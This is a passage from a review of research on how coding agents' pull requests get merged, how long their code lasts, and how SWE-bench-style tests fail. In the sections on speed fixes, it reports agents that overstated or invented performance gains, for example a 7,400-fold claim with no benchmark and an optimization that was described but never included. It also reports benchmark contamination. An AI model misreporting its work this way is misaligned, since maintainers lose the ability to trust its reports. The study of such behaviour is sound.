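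Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests from the same developers in the same projects, so differences in reputation can explain little of the seven-point gap in merge rates. Differences between the tasks could explain more. The Claude Code pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones, and 40% of a sample of merged Claude Code pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human sample.

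### Why the same agent gets different rates

Claude Code's merge rate is 59.0% in AIDev and 83.8% in the study by Watanabe and colleagues. *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (Vaughan, 2026) reports 84.3%, from a study of closed pull requests in 489 Python repositories. The rate is 87.3% in LogicStar's live tracker and 91.5% in the live tracker in Amplifying's *Coding Agents*.

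Open requests account for much of the gap between the two lowest figures. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) lists the outcomes of all 8,106 bug-fix requests in the AIDev subset. Claude Code made 115 of them, of which 66 were merged, 25 were closed without merging, and 24 were still open. Its merge rate is 57% with the open requests included and 73% without them.

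The way requests were selected may explain some of the rest. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 Claude Code requests because they could not find enough human requests by the same developer in the same project. Developers with a track record in the project were therefore more likely to stay in the sample, and their requests may have had a better chance of being merged.

The trackers' figures can differ far more than this. For Google's agent Jules, LogicStar reports a merge rate of 93.0%, while Amplifying reports 43.3%. LogicStar leaves out open requests, but that alone would explain the gap only if more than half of all Jules requests were open. The two trackers probably cover different requests. Amplifying also warns that some of its counts are estimates, and that large counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

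Agents also differ in how much happens before a request becomes public. Copilot opens a draft request without anyone approving the work first, as LogicStar notes, so its failures are public. A developer using Codex can review the code privately, ask for changes or give up, and open a request only when satisfied.

An agent's merge rate rises if its users discard failed attempts before opening pull requests. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt 100 tasks and each produce 60 changes worth merging. The first agent opens a pull request for every attempt, so its merge rate is 60%. The second agent's users discard 30 of its 40 failures first, so 60 of its 70 pull requests are merged, a rate of 86%.

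Real merge rates fit this pattern. Copilot and Devin open requests from bot accounts, while Codex and Claude Code requests, and most of Cursor's, come from the developer's own account (Farrag, 2026, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*). *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) splits the closed AIDev requests by account type. The merge rate was 55% for bot accounts and 81% for developers' accounts, close to the 83% for human-written requests in the same repositories. Private screening could explain the gap, but so could better agents behind the developers' accounts or a prejudice against bots.

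### How the denominator changes a ranking

The bug-fix requests that Alam and colleagues counted give a real case in which the denominator alone decides whether Copilot or Devin looks better.

| | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 845 | 536 |
| Closed without a merge | 713 | 675 |
| Still open | 435 | 38 |
| Merge rate, all requests | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Merge rate, without open requests | 54.2% | 44.3% |
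| Merge rate, also without closures for inactivity (estimate) | 55% | 63% |

Devin's merge rate is half a percentage point higher than Copilot's when all pull requests are counted. When open requests are excluded, Copilot's rate is ten points higher, because 22% of its requests were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's.

Many projects automatically close pull requests that have been inactive for some time. Alam and colleagues read a sample of closed requests and attributed 27 of Devin's 50 closures to inactivity, but only 2 of Copilot's 148. If those shares hold for all closed requests, excluding closures for inactivity puts Devin back ahead by about eight percentage points. This estimate is rough because the sample includes only 50 Devin requests and some of the other categories in the breakdown by agent do not add up.

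The best denominator for a merge rate depends on the question. Open and expired pull requests should be counted when the question is how often a request to an agent ends with code in the project, because they have not been merged. They should be left out when the question is what reviewers think of the code, because reviewers may not have formed an opinion of them.

### Who made the decision

A merge does not show that an independent reviewer approved of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review. Another 7,625 (about 23%) were reviewed only by other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

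More people than this probably looked at the code, since a maintainer can read a request and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this but count every request without comments as unreviewed. They may also have missed some formal approvals, because the 39,122 comments they analysed match the number in AIDev's table of discussion comments, and AIDev stores verdicts such as "approve" in another table. Rahman and colleagues counted review comments instead and found none on 90.6% of requests overall and 98.2% of Codex's.

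It is not clear whether human pull requests get more attention from people than agent ones do. In repositories with both kinds, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent requests and 30.8% of human ones. But Gao and colleagues found that 79% of merged agent requests from developers' accounts had no comment or review from any person other than the submitter, compared with 20% of merged human requests. Gao and colleagues counted formal reviews as well as comments and covered more repositories, which may explain the disagreement.

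Requests from bot accounts seem to get much closer scrutiny, partly because of how GitHub assigns authorship. In the data of Gao and colleagues, only 83 of the 4,751 merged requests from bot accounts had no response from a person. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot is the author of the request, so the developer's own comments count as somebody else's review. A developer who corrects Codex in private does the same work but leaves no comment. Many comments on agent requests are also instructions rather than assessments. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, 26% of people's comments on agent requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, versus 2% on human requests.

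Yoshioka and colleagues found that 77.5% of merged agent requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of merged human requests. Bot accounts opened 4,751 of the 24,014 merged agent requests and presumably seldom merged their own, so nearly all of the rest must have been merged by the developers whose accounts opened them.

A merge in AIDev therefore usually means that the developer who ran the agent was satisfied with the result and had the authority to merge it. This is a real acceptance decision, and the developer may have checked the code carefully. But the same developer also chose the task and perhaps rewrote some of the code, whereas METR's maintainers judged work they had no part in.

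### What predicts a merge

Yoshioka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that uses 64 features, such as the size of the change, the description, the reviews and the submitter, to predict whether a request is merged. They then removed each group of features in turn and measured how much explanatory power the model lost. The model for agent requests lost 76% of its explanatory power without the six features that describe the submitter, which include the number of followers and earlier reviews. Removing the features of the reviews and discussion reduced it by 5%, and removing those of the change itself reduced it by 4%. For human requests, the submitter's features accounted for 69%.

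Reputation does not necessarily matter eighteen times as much as the code, because one of the six features records whether the same account submitted and integrated the request. When it did, the odds of a merge were 5,419 times as high, which suggests that the feature partly records the outcome itself. A developer who merges a request has by definition integrated it, while an open request has no integrator yet. The results for individual agents also support this explanation. The submitter's features matter most for Codex, whose users submit and merge under their own names. For Copilot, which submits from a bot account, the size of the change and its commits matter most, and for Devin, the reviews and discussion matter most.

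Whether a pull request gets merged depends heavily on whether its submitter can merge it, so merge rates don't measure quality alone. An agent whose users mostly work on their own projects will have a higher merge rate than an equally good agent whose users send changes to strangers.

### GitHub's automated reviewer

AI systems now also help review pull requests. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on them but leaves the merge decision to a person. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) followed 689 maintainers who started using it and 1,902 who did not, in 3,937 Python repositories from March 2024 to February 2026. Maintainers started at different times, so the study could compare the change in each one's workload with the change among maintainers who had not yet started.

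After adopting the reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, and each request had about 14% more review comments. Requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the level of the comparison group, while requests from bots kept rising. People's requests also added about 14% fewer lines. However, maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected more work.

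Copilot-reviewed pull requests from people were merged slightly faster than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed, with a 4% higher chance of being merged at any given moment. Copilot-reviewed pull requests from bots had a 21% lower chance than the same comparison group. That group mixes requests from people and bots, and bots' requests may have been merged more slowly even without Copilot's review, so the 21% figure doesn't show that the review slowed them down. The figure also has little to do with coding agents, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents. Most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as those for updating the outside software a project uses.

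Merges are harder to use as a measure when a project adopts an AI reviewer, because the reviewer changes both what people submit and how quickly maintainers merge it. The project's merge rate can rise even if the submitted code has not improved.

### Why requests go unmerged

Unmerged requests, like merged ones, are an unclear sign of code quality. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests from across the five agents and sorted the 562 that were still accessible by hand, according to the main reason for rejection.

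| Main reason | Requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful response from any person | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of another request | 142 | 25% |
| Failed automated tests or build | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

Two-thirds of the requests were abandoned or duplicates, and neither label reflects the quality of the code. A maintainer closed one duplicate because a larger request already included its changes, so the agent's work may well have entered the project through that request. Some requests in the smaller categories had no chance of being merged. One was only a test, marked in its title as not to be merged. Another lacked a signed contributor agreement, a legal document that some projects require.

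Some of the abandoned requests were probably bad, though. A busy maintainer may ignore a poor request after a glance, and a project may keep the better of two requests for the same change. The labels therefore can't show how many of the abandoned requests were false rejections.

Quality seems to matter more for bug fixes. Alam and colleagues read a sample of 326 closed fixes and found that 39% had failed tests, wrong or incomplete code, or a failed build or deployment. Another request had already solved the problem in 22%, and 9% had expired through inactivity. In the Claude Code study, Watanabe and colleagues found no stated reason for 59 of 92 rejections, and developers had opened five of the 92 only to trigger automated checks.

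### Which tasks people give to agents

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but on GitHub somebody first decides whether a task is worth giving to an agent, and the five agents get their tasks in different ways. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, maintainers assign issues to Copilot, developers invoke Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly while they work, and Devin can explore a project and pick tasks itself.

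People also give agents different work from what they do themselves. Watanabe and colleagues classified samples of merged requests and found that 19% of the Claude Code requests involved tests, compared with 5% of the human ones. The figures were 25% and 15% for restructuring existing code, and 22% and 14% for documentation.

Adjusting for task type does not solve the problem. If Copilot had received the same mix of task types as Codex but kept its own merge rate for each type, as given by Rahman and colleagues, its overall rate would still be about 43%, almost the same as its actual rate. The 40-point gap between the two agents must therefore come from differences within each type. Codex may have been the better agent, or it may have received easier tasks. A "bug fix" can be anything from correcting a misspelt variable to repairing a fault that takes a week to find, and AIDev has no measure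 of difficulty that would show which agent got the harder bugs.

Merge rates can even fall when an agent improves. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, so developers give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its merge rate is 83%. A new version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so developers start giving it as many hard tasks as easy ones. Its merge rate drops to about 73%. On a benchmark split evenly between easy and hard tasks, its score would have risen from 55% to about 73%.

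For these reasons, comparing a merge rate of 71.5% with a SWE-bench score, or with the roughly 23% of all patches that both passed the tests and satisfied METR's maintainers, does not show how strict the gatekeepers are. Choosing suitable tasks, discarding failures in private and revising the code all raise the merge rate, while duplicates and neglected requests lower it. A fair comparison would need a list of tasks fixed before any agent tried them and a record of every attempt, including those that developers threw away. AIDev lacks attempts discarded before somebody opened a pull request, because its records start at that point.

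## Whether merged code works and lasts

Merge rates measure how often changes are accepted, regardless of whether the code works or lasts. To check the code itself, researchers have run merged and rejected changes to see whether each one works as described, and have followed merged code for months to see how soon people change it and why.

### Choosing the speed fixes

Speed fixes suit the first kind of check because the claimed improvement can be measured. To collect them, Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 agent pull requests from a later release of AIDev, which runs to 24 October 2025 and adds Jules to the original five agents. A text filter kept 7,660 that read like speed fixes. Language models then kept 1,613 that they judged were mainly meant to make the product itself use less time, memory or other resources. Three of the researchers read those and confirmed 1,262, in 582 repositories.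 Most of those they rejected were new features or rewrites that only mentioned performance.

By the end of the period, developers had merged 625 of the fixes, 480 had closed without a merge, and 157 were still open. Excluding the open requests, the merge rate was 57%. Half of the merges came within 1.2 hours. No reason was given for 61% of the rejections, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 13 cases. In one, Copilot had added a cache to a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim. A reviewer asked what it would save in practice, Copilot conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the request closed four hours after it opened.

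### Re-running the rejected fixes

Qi and colleagues sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven would not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For each of the other 23, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus received the code before and after the change, the description and the claimed numbers, but not the maintainers' decision. It ran the same workload three times on each version and compared the median measurements. The agent used the workload or benchmark in the request if there was one, but had to make up its own in 16 of the 23 cases.

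The rule for whether a claim held was fairly lenient. If c is the claimed ratio of old cost to new cost, and m is the measured ratio, the claim held when

m − 1 ≥ (c − 1)/2.

A fix with a claimed twofold speedup therefore passed if it ran at least 1.5 times as fast, while one with no specific figure claimed had to run at least 1.2 times as fast.

Besides the six fixes whose claims held, four were faster but did not meet the threshold, and 13 showed no valid improvement. Of those 13, six ran slower, including one that made a 1,000-row query 80 times slower. Five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one produced exactly the same program as before because the agent had described an optimization without including it.

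Maintainers were mostly right to reject these fixes if speed was all that mattered, but that doesn't show they knew the claimed speed-ups were false. They may have disliked the code or never got round to merging it. A real speed-up also doesn't make a fix safe to merge, since two of the ten fixes that ran faster broke something. After one of them, a tool that lets AI systems operate a web browser found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page.

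### Re-running the merged fixes

Qi and colleagues picked 30 of the 216 merged fixes that had changed a test, choosing ones they could build and time without a network, a graphics card or a database. They ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes and judged the fix on the largest. They counted a fix as successful if it beat the old code by at least 5%, the difference was statistically significant, and the measured range reached any figure claimed for it.

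Of the 30 fixes, 18 delivered the speedup they promised, three gave a smaller speedup than claimed, six did not make the program at least 5% faster, and three made it slower. The results also depended on the workload. In the Java library java-util, a new way of searching a small table was 9% slower with four entries, but 4.8 times faster with 600. The pull request's test used four.

The researchers then generated tests for every changed line and ran them on both versions, which is how they found the 14 merged fixes that changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions had not mentioned. Ten of these failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function was meant to handle. The java-util search missed an entry if the entries were added in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Another fix changed a rate limiter, which blocks users who send too many requests, so that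 a blocked user could get through when more than 1,024 users were active.

The fixes' own tests could rarely have revealed a problem, and a weak test can lead to a quick merge as well as a pass. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests ran on the old code, they passed there too, so passing them was not evidence that the fix had done anything. Only two of the 30 fixes came with a test that failed on the old code because that code was too slow.

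### Two samples with different rules

The two sets of results can't be meaningfully combined, because "good" has a different definition in each sample. If the definitions matched, the figures (18 of 30 merged fixes good, 6 of 23 rejected fixes good and a merge rate of 57%) would imply that maintainers accept about 75% of good fixes and 41% of bad ones. A correction for reviewer error needs both rates, and METR could only assume the second.

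| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Drawn from fixes that reported a measurement | Picked from fixes that changed a test and were practical to run |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each of three sizes |
| Standard for a claim with a number | Half the claimed gain | The claimed gain, allowing for measurement error |
| Standard for a claim without a number | 1.2 times as fast | 5% better |
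| Result | 6 held, 4 partly, 13 did not | 18 delivered, 3 fell short, 9 did not |

A fix that claimed a 2x speedup but clearly achieved only 1.6x would count as good in the rejected sample and as falling short in the merged one. A fix that claimed no number and ran reliably 10% faster would fail in the rejected sample and pass in the merged one. The second case probably matters more, since 20 of the 30 merged fixes claimed no number, compared with 7 of the 23 rejected ones.

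The way the fixes were selected could also bias the results in either direction. Qi and colleagues warn that their merged sample favours small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear most easily, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the failure rate. Measuring the actual error rate would require testing a random sample of merged and rejected fixes under one rule.

### Evidence and the decision to merge

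Qi and colleagues found no sign that maintainers favored fixes that came with measurements or tests, as they should have if they decided mainly on evidence of a speed-up. Maintainers merged 55% of the closed fixes that changed a test, 58% of those that didn't, and 51% of those with a performance test or benchmark. A measurement appeared in 15% of merged fixes and 20% of rejected ones, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis compared fixes by the same agent.

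The evidence may have been too poor to influence anyone. One of Copilot's tests, for the web build tool Rsbuild, required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old code already finished in about 0.041 milliseconds, so the test would have failed only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower.

Agents also tend to argue for a speed-up rather than measure it. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared speed-related pull requests by agents and people. Among those that made a meaningful change, 46% of the agents' pull requests and 64% of the people's described some validation. Of the pull requests that described validation, 25% of the agents' and 49% of the people's included a benchmark. Agents relied mostly on reasoning about the code, such as pointing out that a loop does fewer steps. This reasoning can be sound, but it can't show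 how much time the program will save. One agent reported a 7,400-fold speed-up without any benchmark code to support it.

### A repository's history with agents

How often a repository's maintainers had merged agents' requests was a much better guide to whether they would merge a speed fix. For each fix, Qi and colleagues calculated the share of other agent requests the maintainers had merged, out of those already decided in the same repository.

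| Share of earlier agent requests merged | Closed speed fixes | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and 91% | 521 | 57% |
| More than 91% | 255 | 84% |

The pattern remained after controlling for the agent, the size of the change, the repository's popularity and other features. When the earlier merge rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a fix being merged were 1.3 times as high (for example, a chance of about 57% instead of 50%).

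The code itself also mattered, however. Deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within agents and within repositories. Fixes that rewrote existing code did better than fixes that added new code around it. In another test, a language model was given 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. It picked the merged one 33 times, usually because it was simpler to read. The model's training data may have included some of the outcomes, and the merged code may already have included improvements that reviewers asked for. Still, the result makes it unlikely that maintainers were deciding only by who sent the code.

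These findings are correlations, since Qi and colleagues did not run an experiment. A repository may have a high merge rate because its maintainers trust agents too easily, or because they give agents suitable tasks and use them well. When Qi and colleagues report no effect of tests or measurements, they mean that they detected none. They advise other researchers to compare merged and rejected work within the same repository before treating merges as a sign of quality.

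### Developers who merge their own agent's work

A repository's history with agents partly reflects the habits of one person, the operator who runs the agent and often merges its work too. Among merged speed fixes, operators merged 81% of those by Codex, 95% of those by Cursor and 84% of those by Claude Code. Fixes from the bot accounts of Copilot, Devin and Jules needed somebody else to merge them.

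Operators made 306 of these merges, 209 of them within an hour of opening the request. In 97% of those quick merges, nobody wrote a comment. In one quick merge, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves on web pages, accepted a 19-line fix by Codex after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store a recording's frequency data so that zooming in would not recalculate it. The new code checks whether it has stored the data for the current recording, but it never records which recording the stored data belong to. The check therefore always fails, and the program recalculates the data whenever it draws from decoded audio.

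People also often merge their own pull requests, which accounts for much of their apparent advantage over agents. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories.

| | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, out of all requests | 41% | 80% |
| Approved by somebody other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
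| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged by somebody other than the author, out of all requests | 39% | 35% |

When people's pull requests were merged without anyone else's approval, the people who wrote them did the merging in 88% of cases. If only merges by someone else count, agents did about as well as people. Overall merge rates would have made human work look twice as acceptable.

Approval may also depend on who submits the change. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated information in the prompts sent to a language model. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and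 the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code can't explain the different outcomes, but the project's attitude to bots might, or the developer may just have known whom to ask.

### Requests that nobody discussed

When nobody comments on a request, the code is the only clue to the decision. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 closed agent requests without comments, all in popular Python projects. For each request, they ran three automated tools on the project before and after the change to measure code complexity, count quality warnings and look for security weaknesses. They merged each rejected request into a private copy of the project to see what it would have done.

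Accepted and rejected requests looked broadly alike. Across both groups, 37% of requests made the code more complex, 31% increased the number of quality warnings, and fewer than 2% changed the number of security weaknesses. The researchers concluded that none of these measures explained which requests were accepted.

That conclusion is too strong for quality warnings. Developers accepted 95.7% of Codex's 4,557 requests and rejected about 200. Of the rejected requests, 46.6% raised the number of warnings, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. With so few rejections, chance alone could move the higher figure by around seven points, so the 17-point gap is probably real. It is still a weak signal, since many accepted requests added warnings too. The most common warnings were for overlong lines and duplicated code, which a maintainer may reasonably tolerate in a useful change.

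### Following code after the merge

A project has to maintain code after merging it. If the code is bad, people will probably have to change it soon. Researchers call the time until someone changes or deletes a line of code the line's survival.

The study compares survival with a hazard ratio. This is the chance that an untouched agent line changes at a given moment, divided by the same chance for a human line. Suppose 1 in 1,000 untouched human lines changes on a given day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 untouched agent lines change that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 1.5 do. Lines still untouched when the study ends count as having survived at least until then.

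The published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people survived longer than lines written by any agent they studied. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories for about a year. Agents' and people's code changed at similar overall rates, but agents' code needed 46% more corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted later changes to the main file in each request, relative to the request's size. By this measure, Claude Code's work changed the least, while Codex's and Devin's changed about as much as people's.

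An earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found that agents' lines changed later than people's when every pull request had equal weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but found no significant difference in the same data when every line had equal weight. The paper shows why the weighting matters with a made-up example in which people send 100 pull requests to a repository. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of human code that has changed is 91% when counted by line but only 1% when counted by pull request.

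### Testing 88 ways to measure survival

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such choices explain the disagreements. They took the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged requests had added to 215 AIDev repositories and followed each one for at least five months, until the end of 2025. They examined nine choices, including how to recognise a moved line, which files to exclude and what counts as a change. Combining the choices that affect survival gave 88 versions of the analysis. Half compared people's code with Devin's, and half with code from the other four agents, which the researchers grouped together because developers supervise them more closely.

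Some measurement choices produced errors. One common method tracks a line by its position in the file, so adding a line at the top can make everything below it look changed. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracked the line itself. Automatically generated files also distorted the comparison, because projects replace them wholesale. One such file held most of the generated lines in the human requests. Excluding generated and copied-in files lowered the share of human lines that changed from 46.5% to 25%.

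Of the 44 analyses of supervised agents, 24 found that the agents' code lasted longer than people's, 19 found no difference and one found that it changed sooner. Copilot accounted for most of the difference. At any moment, its lines were about a third less likely to change than people's lines in the same repositories (95% confidence interval 5% to 54%).

### Why Devin's result depends on the uncertainty

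Whether Devin's code seemed to last longer than people's depended on one large pull request and on how lines were counted. The pull request, to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files, contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and fewer than 5% of those lines changed. Counting every line equally gave a hazard ratio of 0.90, so Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than people's. Excluding that pull request gave 1.42, and counting each block of neighbouring lines once, whatever its length, gave 1.56, so in both cases Devin's code seemed to last less time.

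Whether any of these differences is statistically significant depends on how much independent evidence the lines provide. Lines in the same repository often change together. For example, a single commit that tidied up the code style in lingo.dev changed 128 of Devin's lines. Treating those lines as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. It is safer to group all lines from the same repository and estimate the uncertainty from how much repositories differ from each other.

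The equal-weight estimate of 0.90 has a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if every line is treated as independent, but 0.43 to 1.89 if lines are grouped by repository. Grouping raises the standard error from 0.008 to 0.38, making it nearly fifty times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

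The choice changes the verdict in many of the 22 analyses that compare Devin's code with people's code across all repositories.

| Treatment of the lines | Devin's code lasted longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Grouped by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Grouped by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels marking which requests were Devin's 500 times, repeating the analyses each time. With lines grouped by repository, about a third of the shuffled datasets produced at least three "changed sooner" verdicts. Chance alone could therefore often produce as many as the three found in the real data.

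Comparing code only within the same repository removes differences between projects, and none of the 22 analyses that did this found a clear difference between Devin's code and people's. But only 31 repositories contained code from both, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed more than about three times as often as people's, or less than a third as often. These analyses could therefore have missed a considerable difference in quality in either direction.

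The reanalysis explains some of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Rahman and colleagues applied the study designs of Popescu and colleagues and of Kraishan to their own data. Most differences between individual agents and people disappeared when they compared code from the same repository. When they pooled the agents, they, like Xia and Miller, found no significant difference in overall survival between agent and human code.

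Agents' code may need more bug fixes, as Xia and Miller found, but the evidence is mixed. On the AIDev data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 using keywords in the commit messages to identify corrections, and 1.37 using language models. Neither was statistically significant. The second ratio is in the same direction as Xia and Miller's result, and it deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels much better than the keywords did. But after correcting for the language models' errors, the share of all code-changing commits that fixed a defect was about 24% for supervised agents, Devin and people alike.

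Findings conflict less about who does the later work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent made most of the follow-up fixes to agents' requests, while Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files agents had created. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the later commits that changed agents' code. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. Agents' share of the work is larger if you count only fixes, or only the first few weeks.

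### Survival as evidence of quality

Even a perfect measurement of survival would be an ambiguous measure of quality. People change good code to add features or to satisfy a style checker. Nearly 19% of the edits to line content that Rahman and colleagues recorded changed only the spacing. Bad code can also last a long time if nobody uses it. The faulty java-util search was repaired after it caused problems, but a similar bug in a function that nobody calls could remain for years and count as a success. The wavesurfer.js fix could also survive, since the library still works despite doing unnecessary calculations.

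How much code changes can also depend more on local circumstances than on its quality. In the wandb/weave repository, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of the agents' lines changed and only 1% of the human ones. These samples are small, with as few as 30 lines in one group. The reversal more likely comes from agents and humans working on different parts of each program than from a large difference in the quality of the agents' code between the two projects.

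The reason merged code is later changed is more informative than the fact that it changed. A revert, which removes a merged change, is close to withdrawing acceptance. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days and found that maintainers reverted Codex's work about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. Devin's work looks worse on reverts than on the number of later changes. Counting reverts misses faults that nobody notices or that somebody fixes with a new change, and Kraishan's comparison pools requests from projects that may differ in how readily they revert.

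Later maintenance can also suggest which acceptance decisions to trust. Xia and Miller found that the rate of later change in agents' code, relative to people's, was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of a project's merges made without review. This is consistent with reviewers catching problems that would otherwise need repairing later. But the study did not assign reviews at random, and projects that skip them may also be younger or change faster.

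Survival studies can only follow merged code, because rejected code has no later history in the project. They can therefore reveal a false acceptance, if someone notices the fault and fixes it, but not a false rejection.

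## FrontierCode and the repair of automated tests

Errors in automated tests are easier to study than errors in maintainers' decisions because anyone with the tests can run them on any patch and look for bad patches that pass and good patches that fail. Researchers studied test errors extensively in 2026 and found serious faults in two widely used coding benchmarks.

### What OpenAI's audits found

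Before dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI's o3 model did not solve these tasks consistently, and 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the task description. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) describes the two main kinds of fault. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on function names that the prompt never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked unrelated features from other pull requests.

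OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are more common, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This is still enough to cast doubt on METR's assumption that these tests never reject a patch worth merging.

Contamination can hide unfair tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the function name that a hidden test requires. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes from the benchmark. By April 2026 the top score had reached 93.9%, according to a co-creator of SWE-bench in the online discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. That is about 470 of the 500 tasks, so if 82 are faulty, the top model must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have passed some of those by luck or by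 following the project's conventions rather than by memorization.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI had each one reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

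Overly strict tests, prompts that leave out a requirement and misleading prompts penalise good work, while tests that check too little reward bad work. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests cause fewer failures.

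### Stronger tests and lower scores

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went looking for weak tests directly. Their system uses GPT-5 to write extra tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified, in several steps:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the golden patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on incidental details, such as the wording of an error message.
2. The system works out which nearby lines affect the patch or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for lines that no test has run.
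3. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the golden patch that pass the original tests, and three language models vote on whether each one really behaves differently.
4. If a faulty version gets through, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One task was to change how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. The new code puts the password in an environment variable, which must be text, so the golden patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches didn't convert it but still passed the original test, because that test used only a text password. They failed the stronger test, which also includes non-text passwords.

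Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests, all produced by the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the average drop was 14.6 percentage points. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the average drop was 16.5 points, so weak tests are probably more common in SWE-Bench Pro than OpenAI's counts suggest.

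Stronger tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests contained details copied from the golden patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the results above. If the 53 tasks are left out instead, the average drop is 11.2 points.

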